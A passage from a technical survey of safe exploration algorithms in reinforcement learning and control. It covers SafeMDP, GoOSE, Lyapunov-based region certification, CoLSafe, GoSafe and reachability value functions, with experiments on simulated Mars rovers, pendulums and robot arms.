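The algorithm therefore certifies as safe every state that it could certify with measurements accurate to within $\varepsilon$, and no state that it couldn't certify with perfect measurements. The paper calls this safe and complete exploration.

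The argument about margins is the same as for SafeOpt, but the proof that the agent never gets stranded is new. Every state in the safe set has a path back to the previous round's safe set, and so, round by round, back to the seed. The agent can also reach every state in the safe set from the seed, because each state was one step from a state already in the set when it joined. If the seed is connected, the agent can therefore travel between any two states in the safe set without leaving the certified states. A single starting state with a "stay here" action is a sufficient seed.

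The theorem keeps the assumptions of a norm bound, a Lipschitz constant and bounded noise. It also assumes that there are finitely many states, that actions have deterministic outcomes, and that the algorithm knows those outcomes beforehand, so only safety is unknown. This makes the return test easy, because it is a search on a known graph and involves no statistics. But engineers often know more about which states are dangerous than about where an action will lead.

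The number of measurements needed has the same form as for SafeOpt, with the number of states in $\bar R_0(S_0)$ replacing the number of reachable settings. It doesn't include the steps spent moving between measurements. Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, count time steps instead, so they multiply by the diameter of the environment, which is roughly the number of steps between the two states that are furthest apart.

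### The Mars experiment

To test SafeMDP, Turchetta and colleagues simulated a rover on a real height map of Mars. The area measured 120 by 70 metres and was divided into 8,400 cells, each one metre across. The rover started on fairly level ground. One corner had a hill it could not climb, and another had a crater it could enter but not leave.

The rover could climb slopes of at most 30°, and the experimenters set the safety threshold at a more cautious 25°, or about 47 centimetres of climb per one-metre step. Safety here depends on the move and its direction, because the rover can safely descend some slopes that it cannot safely climb. The experimenters therefore added an artificial state for every move, so that the algorithm could treat a move's safety like a state's. A Gaussian process over the heights gave the intervals. The transition model treated the planet as flat, with every cell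 open to its neighbours, and did not mark the crater as a trap. The rover stayed out of it because the algorithm could not certify any way back up.

Each method ran for 525 iterations or until the rover first attempted an unsafe move. SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area and went around the crater. Some safe moves near the rim remained uncertified, as the model would have needed more data there. The four baselines each left something out:

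- Without the return test, the rover soon reached a state from which it had no safe path to its next target.
- With the return test but no safety constraint, the algorithm concluded from its flat map that it could return from anywhere. The rover drove over the crater's edge and eventually attempted an unsafe move.
- Without expanders, the rover simply measured wherever the certified moves were most uncertain. It stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area in the same number of iterations.
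- With random moves, the rover explored a little and then attempted an unsafe move.

The first two baselines are the most informative, because each had one half of what SafeMDP requires and failed for lack of the other.

The experiment was less strict than the theorem, however. In the theorem, the interval extends $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ standard deviations either side of the mean, where

$$\beta_t = 2B + 300\,\gamma_t \ln^3(t/\delta)$$

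and $\gamma_t$ is again the information term, not the discount factor. With $\delta = 0.05$, and even with $\gamma_t$ as low as 1, this comes to about 490 standard deviations in round 525. No useful move would ever qualify. The experimenters fixed $\beta_t$ at 2 in every round instead, with the aim of making each iteration safe rather than the whole run. They also certified moves directly from the Gaussian process intervals and used the Lipschitz constant only to find expanders, and they had to tune the kernel to get both safety and reasonable progress. The comparison with the baselines is still convincing about the need for both tests. It is one stretch of terrain, though, and the absence of failures there doesn't confirm the theorem's probability.

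### Exploring only where it pays

SafeMDP maps the safe region and ignores reward. Wachi and Sui's SNO-MDP also takes reward into account. Like StageOpt, it first expands the safe set and then looks for the best policy inside it, judging each state by the optimistic bound on its reward.

The weakness of this plan is that the first phase can take very long. Wachi and Sui therefore also track an optimistic safe set, which contains every state that might still turn out to be safe, reachable and returnable. It is built from the same three tests, but with the upper safety bound in place of the lower one. From time to time the algorithm solves an imaginary planning problem on this larger set, with the reward

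$$r'(s) = \begin{cases} \text{lower reward bound} & \text{if } s \text{ is in the safe set} \\ \text{upper reward bound} & \text{if } s \text{ is only in the optimistic set} \end{cases}$$

This favours leaving the safe set as much as the data allow. If the best plan still stays inside the safe set, further exploration cannot be worthwhile, so the first phase ends.

For example, suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the rover is in a certified cell with a reward of at least 0.6 per step. Staying there forever gives a discounted return of at least 6. An uncertified cell might give a reward of as much as 0.8 per step, but the rover would first spend three steps receiving 0.3 each. That plan could return about 6.6, so the rover keeps exploring. If new data lower the optimistic estimate of the uncertified cell's reward to 0.7, the plan returns at most about 5.9 and the rover can stop exploring.

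Early stopping preserves both the safety guarantee and the guarantee that the final policy is close to the best available. Wachi and Sui also tested a more practical version, which weighs each uncertain state by the probability that it is safe instead of assuming that it is. This version keeps the safety guarantee but loses the guarantee that the final policy is close to the best.

The experiment compared all the variants on a 40 by 30 grid of Mars terrain with a randomly generated reward. Scores are relative to a rover that knew all rewards and slopes in advance, which scored 1.00. SNO-MDP scored 0.81 with the practical stopping rule, 0.78 with the provable one and 0.49 with neither. SafeMDP scored 0.34. An earlier reward-seeking method, which doesn't guarantee near-optimal reward, scored 0.59, so it did better than exploring the whole safe set first. No method took an unsafe action.

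GoOSE, which explores only as far as a proposal requires, also works for moving agents, where the proposal is a destination. If the destination is in the optimistic set but not yet certified, GoOSE ranks the uncertain states by how useful they are for getting there, for instance by the length of the path through them. It then measures a certified state that might help to certify the highest-ranked uncertain state. This continues until the destination is either certified or leaves the optimistic set, in which case GoOSE takes a new proposal.

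GoOSE also expands the safe set faster. SafeMDP applies its three tests once per round, whereas GoOSE repeats them until the set stops changing. On the nine-cell grid, GoOSE would certify C and G in the first round from the measurement at A alone. Turchetta and colleagues give the example of a chain of $m$ states where each state's lower bound certifies the next. SafeMDP needs $m-1$ rounds to certify the chain, and GoOSE needs one.

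On Mars maps with sides of 100 to 150 cells, GoOSE found a first safe path to its goal with 30% of the measurements that SafeMDP needed and 12.7% of its exploration cost. The earlier reward-seeking method had only 0.7% of SafeMDP's exploration cost, since it is designed to minimise that cost. But it took about five times as long as SafeMDP to compute each step, and it cannot guarantee finding a path where one exists. GoOSE keeps SafeMDP's worst-case guarantee because in the worst case it has to explore everything.

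Neither set of experiments tested returnability much. For GoOSE, the limit applied to the steepness of a move in either direction. For SNO-MDP, it applied to the slope at a cell, whichever way the rover was heading. In both cases a rover that had safely entered a cell could safely leave the way it came, so no crater was safe to enter but unsafe to leave. Both also used fixed values of $\beta$ (3 for GoOSE, 2 for SNO-MDP), as the first Mars experiment had.

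### When actions have uncertain outcomes

All of these algorithms assume that a rover always reaches the cell it heads for. If it sometimes slips diagonally instead, then on the nine-cell grid a rover that drives from A right towards B or down towards D may end up in E, the trap. The rover must therefore stay in A, although six other cells are safe.

Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, extended GoOSE to this case. Their algorithm knows the probability of each outcome but not which one will occur. It begins with the set $I$ of states that pass the regularity test, and looks for those that can return to the current safe set $S$. One step of the return operator is

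$$r(S,I) = S \cup \{s \in I : \text{some } a \text{ has } P(T(s,a) \in S) > 0 \text{ and } P(T(s,a) \in I) = 1\}$$

So the action must have some chance of getting back to $S$ and no chance of leaving $I$. As in SafeMDP, repeating this step allows for longer routes back to $S$.

A slip might still leave the agent in a state that belongs to $I$ but has no way back itself. The algorithm therefore removes all states without a way back and repeats the whole calculation with the smaller set in place of $I$, because some of the remaining states may have relied on the ones it removed. It stops when there is nothing left to remove. From every remaining state, the agent has an action that is certain to keep it among these states, and a sequence of such actions that might bring it home. Since it can try again after every slip, it eventually gets home with probability 1.

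The way in needs the same care. Let $R$ be the set of states that survive the return calculation. The arrival operator is

$$m(S,R) = S \cup \{s \in R : \text{some } z \in S \text{ and } a \text{ have } P(T(z,a) = s) > 0 \text{ and } P(T(z,a) \in R) = 1\}$$

The agent may aim for a new state only if every other state it might land in is also safe and allows it to return. The algorithm applies this operator repeatedly too, so that states several moves away can qualify.

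Shinde and colleagues tested this with a simulated ground robot on eight maps with danger zones. The robot reached its intended position only 35% of the time and otherwise slipped to one side or the other. The baseline was GoOSE with one improvement, a check that the next intended state was safe. They also tested a version for continuous positions and a task in which a robot arm had to push its way between containers without tipping any too far. The containers looked identical but differed in weight and balance.

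| Experiment | Method | Reached the goal | Violated safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid (80 trials) | Baseline | 35% | 65% |
| | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 100% | 0% |
| Continuous positions (425 runs per method) | Baseline | 41.8% | 49.8% |
| | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 70.4% | 6.8% |
| | Safe Stochastic Explorer, relaxed when stuck | 88.5% | 9.9% |
| Containers (55 trials) | Baseline, relaxed when stuck | 36.4% | 50.9% |
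| | Safe Stochastic Explorer, relaxed when stuck | 81.8% | 3.6% |
| | The same, assuming more randomness | 76.4% | 0% |

"Relaxed when stuck" means that the algorithm lowers $\beta$ by 1% whenever it runs out of states to explore, down to a minimum of 1.45. The robot therefore becomes less cautious when it can't identify a safe way forward from its data. On the continuous maps, lowering $\beta$ in this way raised the success rate by 18 percentage points and the violation rate by 3.

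The grid results are by far the best, and only the grid version has the return guarantee. Shinde and colleagues dropped that guarantee for continuous positions because complicated sets are too difficult to track there without a very fine grid. Their Gaussian model of the slips is a further obstacle, because a Gaussian slip can in principle be any size, so no action keeps the robot inside a bounded region with probability 1. The continuous version instead calculates an approximate safety interval for the whole spread of places where the robot might land. Shinde and colleagues attribute its violations mainly to poorly chosen Gaussian process parameters.

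Another difficulty is that the containers move when the arm pushes them, which can block the way back and leave the arm stuck between them. In a hardware demonstration, an arm fitted with a spatula moved through an easy and a hard arrangement of weighted Pringles cans without tipping any of them too far. A comparison run that headed straight for the goal knocked cans over.

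## Certified regions in continuous state spaces

On a finite grid, an algorithm can list every state and work out which ones allow a safe return. Continuous positions and speeds cannot be listed this way, so Shinde and colleagues dropped their return guarantee for that case. An older method, presented in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017), provides a return guarantee with a neural network policy. It certifies a region whose shape is chosen so that one-step checks are enough to prove that the system can return safely from anywhere inside it.

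### Lyapunov functions and level sets

Consider an inverted pendulum, a pole that a motor at its pivot tries to keep upright. Its state consists of an angle and a speed of rotation, and the goal is the rest point, where the pole is upright and still. A *Lyapunov function* $v$ gives every state a number that is zero at the rest point and positive everywhere else, like height in a bowl. A *level set* contains all states up to a certain height:

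$$\mathcal{V}(c) = \{s : v(s) \le c\}$$

Let $f(s,a)$ be the state that follows when the system takes action $a$ in state $s$. Suppose that the policy $\pi$ moves the system downhill from every state in the level set except the rest point:

$$v\big(f(s,\pi(s))\big) < v(s)$$

The next state is then lower than the current one, so it is also in $\mathcal{V}(c)$, as are all later states. If the dynamics are continuous, the system eventually settles at the rest point. Control engineers call such a set a *region of attraction*. Returnability is guaranteed within it because the policy itself brings the system back to the rest point. The condition must hold throughout the level set, since a step to a lower state could otherwise be followed by a step up and out of the set.

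Finding a suitable $v$ is not easy in general. For a mechanical system, energy is a good candidate. Another is the total undiscounted future cost under the policy. If every state other than the rest point has a positive cost $r$, then $v(s) = r + v(\text{next state})$, so $v$ is lower at the next state by exactly $r$.

### How a Gaussian process certifies a level set

The true dynamics are unknown, so Berkenkamp and colleagues start from a rough model and let a Gaussian process learn its errors from observed transitions. For each state and action, this gives a predicted next state $\mu(s,a)$ and a limit $\beta\sigma(s,a)$ on how far off the prediction could be. If $v$ changes by at most $L_v$ per unit of distance, the pessimistic bound on the next height is

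$$\bar v(s,a) = v(\mu(s,a)) + L_v\,\beta\,\sigma(s,a)$$

Nobody can check infinitely many states. The algorithm therefore lays a grid over the state space so that every state is within a distance $\tau$ of a grid point, and applies a stricter test at the grid points in the level set:

$$\bar v(s,\pi(s)) < v(s) - L_\Delta\,\tau, \qquad L_\Delta = L_v L_f (L_\pi + 1) + L_v$$

The margin $L_\Delta\tau$ is the most that the drop in height could change between a grid point and the states around it. $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ are the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics and the policy. The model's error bounds hold with probability at least $1-\delta$. If they hold and all the grid points pass, the whole level set is a region of attraction.

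The neural network affects this test only through its outputs at the grid points and its Lipschitz constant. The pendulum's policy network had two hidden layers of 32 neurons, with more than a thousand weights. SafeOpt could not search a space that large, but the number of checks in this test depends on the number of state variables, not the number of weights. A network that reacts sharply to small changes in its input needs a wider margin or a finer grid.

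As an example, suppose a system has a single state variable, its next state is $1.5s + a$, and the action is limited to between −1 and 1. Beyond a distance of 2 from the rest point, no allowed action can bring the system back. The policy is $a = -s$, cut off at the action limits, and $v(s) = |s|$ (the theory requires a smooth function, but this one keeps the arithmetic simple). Then $L_v = 1$, $L_f = 1.5$ and $L_\pi = 1$, so $L_\Delta = 4$, and a grid with $\tau = 0.01$ requires a margin of 0.04.

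At $s = 1.6$ the next state is 1.4. The height drops by 0.2, so the point passes if the model's error is certain to be below 0.16. At $s = 1.8$ the drop is only 0.1, and the error must be below 0.06. If the error bound is 0.15 everywhere, the certified region ends at about 1.62. With an error bound of 0.05 it ends at 1.82, and with a perfect model it ends at 1.92, still 0.08 short of the true limit because of the grid.

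The test also fails very close to the rest point, where the height can hardly decrease any further. With a perfect model, it fails for states within 0.08 of zero. For these states, the algorithm has to rely on the safe seed, which in this method is an initial policy known to stabilise the system in a small region.

### Growing the region from inside

Exploratory actions face a weaker test than the policy does. They may take the system uphill, provided that it is certain to land inside the certified region:

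$$\mathcal{S} = \{(s,a) : s \in \mathcal{V}(c),\ \bar v(s,a) \le c\}$$

Suppose the region in the example ends at 1.6 and the error bound is 0.15. From $s = 0.6$, the algorithm may take the outward action $a = 0.5$, because the next state will be at most 1.55. From $s = 0.8$, the same action could take the system to 1.85, so the algorithm must not take it.

The algorithm chooses the permitted state-action pair with the widest interval for the next height and observes the result. Each measurement also reduces the uncertainty about nearby states, including some just outside the region. The algorithm then adjusts the policy and searches for the largest level set that passes the test. *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016) had already expanded a region of attraction through safe experiments, but for a fixed policy.

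The theorem resembles SafeOpt's. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every certified region lies within the true region of attraction and no exploratory action leaves it. After finitely many measurements, the permitted pairs include every pair an ideal learner could certify if it knew the next heights to within $\varepsilon$. This exploration guarantee requires finding the policy with the largest certifiable region in every round, which is computationally intractable. The practical version improves the network by gradient descent, with a penalty for failing the downhill test, and then calculates the region for the resulting policy. If the region shrinks, the algorithm can return to the previous policy. This version keeps the safety guarantee but loses the exploration guarantee.

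Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum whose motor was too weak to stop the pole from falling once it leaned past a certain angle. The rough model assumed too small a mass and no friction, so the initial policy pushed too weakly and was safe only near the upright position. After 50 data points, the certified region was much larger and still lay within the true safe region. The new policy also performed far better, and the pole never fell during learning.

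They set $\beta$ to 2, as in the drone and Mars experiments. Each state's check then holds with high probability individually, but not jointly with all the others, and the guarantee for a level set requires the check to hold at every grid point in it.

The exploration theorem also assumes that the algorithm can measure at any certified state it chooses. The practical version steers to the chosen state using the current policy as a backup, but some certified states may be out of reach. A simulator can be set to the chosen state directly, but on hardware someone might have to reset the system to that state before each measurement.

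In *Safety-Guided Deep Reinforcement Learning via Online Gaussian Process Estimation*, Fan and Li (2019) loosened the method to handle a high-dimensional walking task. A neural network estimates the total future safety cost and serves as the Lyapunov function, while a Gaussian process models how this estimate changes between steps. The learner fell much less often during training. But the Gaussian process is trained on differences between the network's own outputs, so its bounds are valid only if the network's errors behave like bounded noise. The method also runs no check over a grid, so it steers the learner away from danger without certifying a region.

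### Why the method does not scale

With 100 cells along each axis, the number of checks grows as follows:

| State variables | Example | Grid cells | Time at a billion checks per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Pendulum | $10^4$ | 10 microseconds |
| 4 | Pole on a moving cart | $10^8$ | 0.1 seconds |
| 12 | Drone (position, velocity, orientation, rotation) | $10^{24}$ | 32 million years |

Using 100 cells per axis also gives less accuracy in higher dimensions, because the theorem measures distance by adding the differences along all axes. If every variable ranges from −1 to 1, $\tau$ is 0.02 for two variables and 0.12 for twelve, so the safety margin is six times as wide for the same Lipschitz constants. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest a grid that is finer only where necessary. They also point out that the checks need not run in real time because the system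 can keep using its last certified policy, which helps with four variables but not with twelve.

The amount of data is a second problem, because the time for exact Gaussian process inference grows with the cube of the number of data points. The pendulum needed 50 data points, but a robot that records 60 transitions per second collects 216,000 in an hour. Exact inference on these would take on the order of $10^{16}$ operations and require storing a matrix of about 370 gigabytes.

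One could avoid the grid by using the model to predict many steps ahead and checking whether the system gets home. But then errors accumulate. Suppose each prediction adds an error of up to $e$, and the closed loop (the system together with its policy) stretches distances by a factor of up to $L$ per step. After $k$ steps the error can be as large as

$$e\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{k-1})$$

With $e = 0.01$ and $L = 1.2$, the error could reach about 11.8 after 30 steps. If the safe range is only a few units wide, the prediction becomes useless well before step 30. If the closed loop instead shrinks distances by a factor of 0.9 at each step, the error stays below about 0.1 however far ahead the model predicts. The Lyapunov test avoids this growth because it predicts only one step ahead, but it needs the grid to do so.

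### Replacing the Gaussian process with an average

*Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* presents CoLSafe, a version of SafeOpt designed to reduce the computation needed as data accumulate. CoLSafe estimates each value by a weighted average of the measurements within a distance $\lambda$, the *bandwidth*. In a simulation with a robot arm, CoLSafe took 12.3 seconds to choose the last of 410 trials, and SafeOpt took about an hour. Matrix inversion alone can hardly explain that hour, even though its time grows with the cube of the number of measurements, because a laptop inverts a matrix with 410 rows in a fraction of a second. SafeOpt probably spent most of the time on predictions for the whole grid of settings.

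CoLSafe's safe set had stopped growing by trial 60. SafeOpt's grew more slowly but ended up larger, so CoLSafe's bounds, which take less computation, are also more cautious. On a real robot arm with three adjustable gains, CoLSafe improved the reward faster than SafeOpt and had no failures.

Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, extended this to agents that move. Their CoLSafe-MDP keeps the reachability and returnability tests of the earlier Mars algorithms and replaces only the estimator. For each state it stores a few running sums. A new measurement changes only the sums of states within the bandwidth, so an update takes the same time after a million measurements as after ten. With noise of size $\sigma$, the error bound is

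$$\beta_t(s) = L\lambda + \frac{\sigma}{\kappa_t(s)}\sqrt{2\,(1+\nu_t(s))\,\ln\!\left(\frac{2|\mathcal{S}|}{\delta}\sqrt{1+\nu_t(s)}\right)}$$

where $\kappa_t(s)$ is the sum of the weights, $\nu_t(s)$ the sum of their squares and $|\mathcal{S}|$ the number of states. If every measurement within the bandwidth has weight 1, both sums equal the number of such measurements.

The second term comes from noise and shrinks as measurements accumulate. The first term doesn't shrink, because a measurement taken at a distance $\lambda$ may differ from the value at $s$ by as much as $L\lambda$, and averaging doesn't help if all the nearby measurements differ in the same direction. In one experiment, Murali and colleagues used $L = 0.08$, $\lambda = 1$, $\sigma = 0.04$, $\delta = 0.05$ and 400 states. With these values, the bound is about 0.33 after one nearby measurement and 0.10 after a hundred, and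 it never falls below 0.08. Certifying a neighbouring cell requires a further margin of 0.08 because of the Lipschitz constant. Even with unlimited data, a cell therefore typically needs to be about 0.16 above the threshold before it can be used to certify its neighbour.

In return, the method needs no RKHS norm bound.

On a map of Martian terrain, Murali and colleagues compared CoLSafe-MDP with SNO-MDP, which uses Gaussian processes. CoLSafe-MDP finished exploring in 0.79 seconds with no violations, while SNO-MDP took 10.73 seconds and had one. CoLSafe-MDP also certified 1,979 safe states, compared with 674 for SNO-MDP. This comparison is less informative than it looks, because the version of SNO-MDP they used is designed to stop expanding its safe set early. The figure of 1,979 also cannot be the number of different safe cells on one 40 by 40 map, which has only 1,600 cells, a sixth of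 them unsafe.

The difference in computing time is more convincing, since it follows from how the algorithm works. But CoLSafe-MDP still needs a finite list of states and known transitions. It solves the problem of too much data but doesn't reduce the number of cells, which remains $10^{24}$.

### Regions defined by a plan

*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) assumes that engineers can supply a small safe region and a controller that keeps the system inside it. For a car, this might mean driving slowly in the middle of the lane. Any other state counts as safe if the algorithm can find a sequence of actions that is certain to return the system to this region without breaking a constraint. Instead of storing the safe set, the algorithm searches for such a sequence at each time step. If it finds no new sequence, it can follow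 the rest of the previous one.

The plan has to work for every state the system might be in, so the algorithm encloses the possible states in an ellipsoid and calculates a new ellipsoid for each step ahead. It linearises the rough model around the centre of the current ellipsoid, which turns it into another ellipsoid. It then enlarges the result to allow for an error of up to

$$\beta\,\sigma + L_g\,\ell + \tfrac{1}{2}L_{\nabla h}\,\ell^2$$

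in each state variable, where $\ell$ is the greatest distance from the centre to the edge. The first term is the Gaussian process's uncertainty at the centre. The second allows the unknown part of the dynamics to vary across the ellipsoid, with Lipschitz constant $L_g$. The third covers the curvature of the rough model, which the linear approximation ignores.

An ellipsoid in 12 dimensions takes 90 numbers to describe (12 for its centre and 78 for its shape), compared with $10^{24}$ grid cells. However, errors grow over several steps, because a wide ellipsoid has a large $\ell$, which makes the next one wider still, and because each ellipsoid must enclose a shape that it doesn't fit exactly. The method therefore works best with short plans, a system that its controller already stabilises well, or a very good model. Koller and colleagues tested it on a simulated pendulum. They acknowledge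 that a suitable safe region and controller are difficult to find for general systems.

Planning can remove the need for resets too. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) guarantees exploration without resets when the constraints are unknown, but it requires the dynamics to be known exactly. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) covers the opposite case, in which the constraints are known and the dynamics are unknown. Unknown dynamics make it harder to collect data on purpose, because the agent cannot reliably steer to the state where it needs data.

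Their solution is to look for a plan that obeys the constraints and ends in the safe set under every model consistent with the data, and that passes through a state with large uncertainty under at least one of those models. If the agent reaches that state, it gets an informative measurement. If it doesn't, the difference between the predicted and actual path gives information about the dynamics. The agent has to keep a return trip available but doesn't have to complete it.

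Prajapat and colleagues prove that, in one continuous run, the agent stays safe with high probability and learns the dynamics to a chosen accuracy in finite time. Noise limits this accuracy. The proof assumes a norm bound, Lipschitz constants and the ability to move around within the safe set, and its constants contain the sum $1 + L + L^2 + \dots$ introduced above. In tests on car racing and drone navigation, the method converged quickly to near-optimal policies while staying safe.

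*Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (2024) uses neural networks as the model. An ordinary learner proposes actions, and a planner corrects them if necessary. The planner uses an ensemble of networks to predict several tubes, which are regions around a planned path that should contain the real path. All the tubes must satisfy the constraints. The networks initially need only recorded data from safe behaviour. The method had far fewer violations than comparable learners, though it did not eliminate them. Adding even an inaccurate physical model to the ensemble could reduce violations by another factor of ten, but some still remained. Planning was still too slow for a real robot, and scaling to higher dimensions and larger networks remained an open problem.

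### Certifying the reset

Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, keep resets but require the algorithm to certify that a reset will be possible. They describe each control strategy by a few parameters and estimate the probability that the system is in the safe region at a given time and the probability that it ends in an area from which it can be reset. A new strategy qualifies when the pessimistic bounds on both probabilities are high enough. The method doesn't need a prior model of the dynamics, which may be random.

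The definition of safety requires the system to be in the safe region with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ at each moment separately, which is weaker than requiring it to stay there throughout a run with that probability. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, more than 10% of runs could leave the region at some point, because different runs could leave at different moments.

The theorem also requires a lot of data. For sufficiently smooth dynamics, learning from $N$ strategies takes on the order of $N^3$ runs of each one. Ignoring constants, that is a billion runs per strategy for $N = 1{,}000$. The experiment used 1,000 strategies for a point moving in a plane, with each one's probabilities estimated from 200 simulated paths.

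With a strict threshold of $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the learned safety map had a mean squared error of 0.70 over randomly chosen strategies, compared with 0.002 without a restriction. The larger error is less alarming than it looks because the estimator sets the probability of safety to zero where it has no data, so strategies that the threshold kept out of reach are treated as unsafe. Brogat-Motte and colleagues also found that strategies close to the threshold act as bottlenecks, which can stop exploration even within a connected set of safe strategies.

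### Two safe islands

A more fundamental difficulty arises when the safe set has two separate parts. Suppose the settings from 0 to 2 and from 3 to 5 are safe, but those between 2 and 3 are unsafe. The safe seed is at 1 and the best setting is at 4.

SafeOpt's rule can never get from the first island to the second, even with perfect measurements. To certify $x'$ on the second island from $x$ on the first, it needs $f(x) \ge L\,d(x,x')$. But there is an unsafe setting $z$ between them, with $f(z) < 0$. By the Lipschitz condition,

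$$f(x) \le f(z) + L\,d(x,z) < L\,d(x,z) < L\,d(x,x')$$

So no safe setting on the first island can score high enough. This argument does not strictly apply to a rule that uses the new setting's own Gaussian process interval, but in practice such a rule usually stops at the gap too, because the algorithm cannot measure inside it.

The other methods in this section have the same limitation. Berkenkamp and colleagues use level sets that are connected by construction, so they form a single region around the rest point. Prajapat and colleagues restrict their exploration theorem to safe policies that are connected to those already certified, because finding other safe policies could require running an unsafe one.

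How much this matters depends on what the islands consist of. If they are states, the agent would have to physically cross unsafe ground to reach another island, so staying on the first is right. If they are controller settings, an engineer can change a gain from 1 to 4 without trying 2.5, and lacks only evidence that 4 is safe.

Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, get this evidence by trying the setting and stepping in if the trial goes wrong. On a robot, a bad controller usually takes a while to cause a failure, and sensors can follow the state as it drifts towards danger. GoSafe therefore certifies pairs consisting of a controller setting and a starting state. It works in three stages:

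1. It runs SafeOpt from the normal starting state until it has explored the first island.
2. It tries certified combinations of settings and other starting states. This gives it a region of states, each with at least one setting known to be safe from there.
3. It tries settings from anywhere in the range, including uncertified ones, while monitoring the state. If the state reaches the border of the certified region, GoSafe switches to a setting that is certified for that state.

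A stage 3 trial that ends without a switch proves the new setting safe, and GoSafe returns to stage 1 to explore the island around it. If GoSafe had to switch during the trial, the setting may still be safe, so GoSafe can try it again once the certified region has grown.

GoSafe has the same safety guarantee as SafeOpt. It finds the best setting overall only if the controller with that setting keeps the system within the region of states that the algorithm can certify. A controller that lets the system swing far out before recovering would trigger the switch every time, so the algorithm would never discover its island.

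Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe by tuning two gains on a real Furuta pendulum, a pole hinged to the end of a rotating arm. The global search began after 20 trials in stage 1 and 100 in stage 2. Most of its trials ended early with a switch to the backup controller, but it eventually found a second safe area, whose best controller was slightly better than the best in the first. They ran the whole procedure several times, and the pole never fell. An ordinary constrained optimisation method found a similar controller after only 28 trials in one run and 18 in another, but it had 10 failures in the first run and 7 in the second.

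Besides requiring extra trials, GoSafe reintroduces some difficulties that SafeOpt avoided by ignoring the state. Stage 2 requires the experimenter to start the robot from many different states. The certified pairs also lie in a larger space. The pendulum has four state variables and two gains, so a full grid with 100 cells per axis would have $10^{12}$ cells. The theorem also assumes continuous monitoring, but the sensors delivered 50 measurements per second. To compensate, the experimenters switched before the state reached the border, at a pessimistic safety margin of 1 instead of 0.

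## Value functions that carry danger backward in time

A car is travelling at 20 m/s towards an obstacle 20 metres ahead, with no room to steer around it. Its brakes can reduce its speed by at most 8 m/s every second, so it needs $20^2/(2 \cdot 8) = 25$ metres to stop. Even with full braking, it will hit the obstacle about 1.4 seconds later, at about 9 m/s, although its current distance from the obstacle still looks comfortable.

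This is how SafeOpt's fifth premise, that each trial measures safety immediately, fails for a moving agent. The distance of 20 metres is a correct safety margin now, but the algorithm needs a number that accounts for the future, such as the smallest distance the car will reach if it brakes as hard as it can. A standard tool for calculating such numbers in reinforcement learning is the *Bellman recursion*, which works out the value of a state from the values of the states that follow it.

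### Across space and across time

SafeOpt extends safety estimates across space, from measured points to similar ones, so it can certify a point before trying it. This fails if the assumed Lipschitz constant or norm bound is too low, or if safety changes abruptly, as it does at the edge of a cliff.

A Bellman recursion passes the estimate for a state back to the states that lead to it, however different they look. It doesn't require a Lipschitz constant, but it does require a model or recorded transitions to establish which states follow which. If the estimate for a later state is wrong, the recursion passes the error back too. An agent that learns only from its own transitions has no evidence of danger to pass back until it has recorded a transition into failure.

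It is difficult to do both by calculating the safety value at a few states and extending it to their neighbours, because the safety value can change much faster than the margin. With full braking, a car at distance $d$ and speed $v$ ends up $d - v^2/16$ metres from the obstacle, which is −5 in the example (5 metres past the point of impact). If the car were 1 m/s faster, this number would be about 2.6 metres lower, although the present distance would be the same.

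El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, derive a general limit. If the margin has Lipschitz constant $L_g$ and the dynamics have constant $L_f$, then over a horizon $T$ the Lipschitz constant of the safety value can be as large as

$$L_g\, e^{(L_f - \lambda)T}$$

where $\lambda$ is the rate of discounting, assumed here to be less than $L_f$. With $L_g = 1$, $L_f = 1$ per second and $\lambda = 0.1$, the limit after five seconds is about 90. A safety value of 0.9 would then certify only the states within a distance of 0.01. This is a worst case, and many systems are gentler, but an engineer who knows how fast the margin changes cannot simply use the same constant for the safety value.

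### Three safety values

Papers use three main quantities to summarise future danger. In each recursion below, $s'$ is the next state.

The first is the expected discounted cost of a policy $\pi$:

$$V_c^\pi(s) = c(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V_c^\pi(s')\right]$$

This is the cost from the constrained Markov decision process, calculated for a particular starting state, so it is also an average that gives little weight to late harm.

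The second is the probability of ever failing. It is 1 in a failure state, and in any other state it is the average over the possible next states:

$$P^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[P^\pi(s')\right]$$

A failure counts the same whether it happens early or late. But a near miss doesn't count at all, so the agent gets no warning until it fails.

The third is the worst future safety margin under the best possible policy. If actions have certain outcomes, the recursion, which *CrossSafe* (2026) uses for robots, is

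$$V(s) = \min\left\{g(s),\ \max_a V(s')\right\}$$

A state can be no safer than its present margin or than the best state the agent can move to next. $V(s)$ is at least 0 exactly when some policy can avoid failure forever. The zero level of $V$ is therefore the edge of the largest safe set that any controller could achieve. Control engineers call this approach *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* and traditionally compute $V$ on a grid, which limits them to about five state variables.

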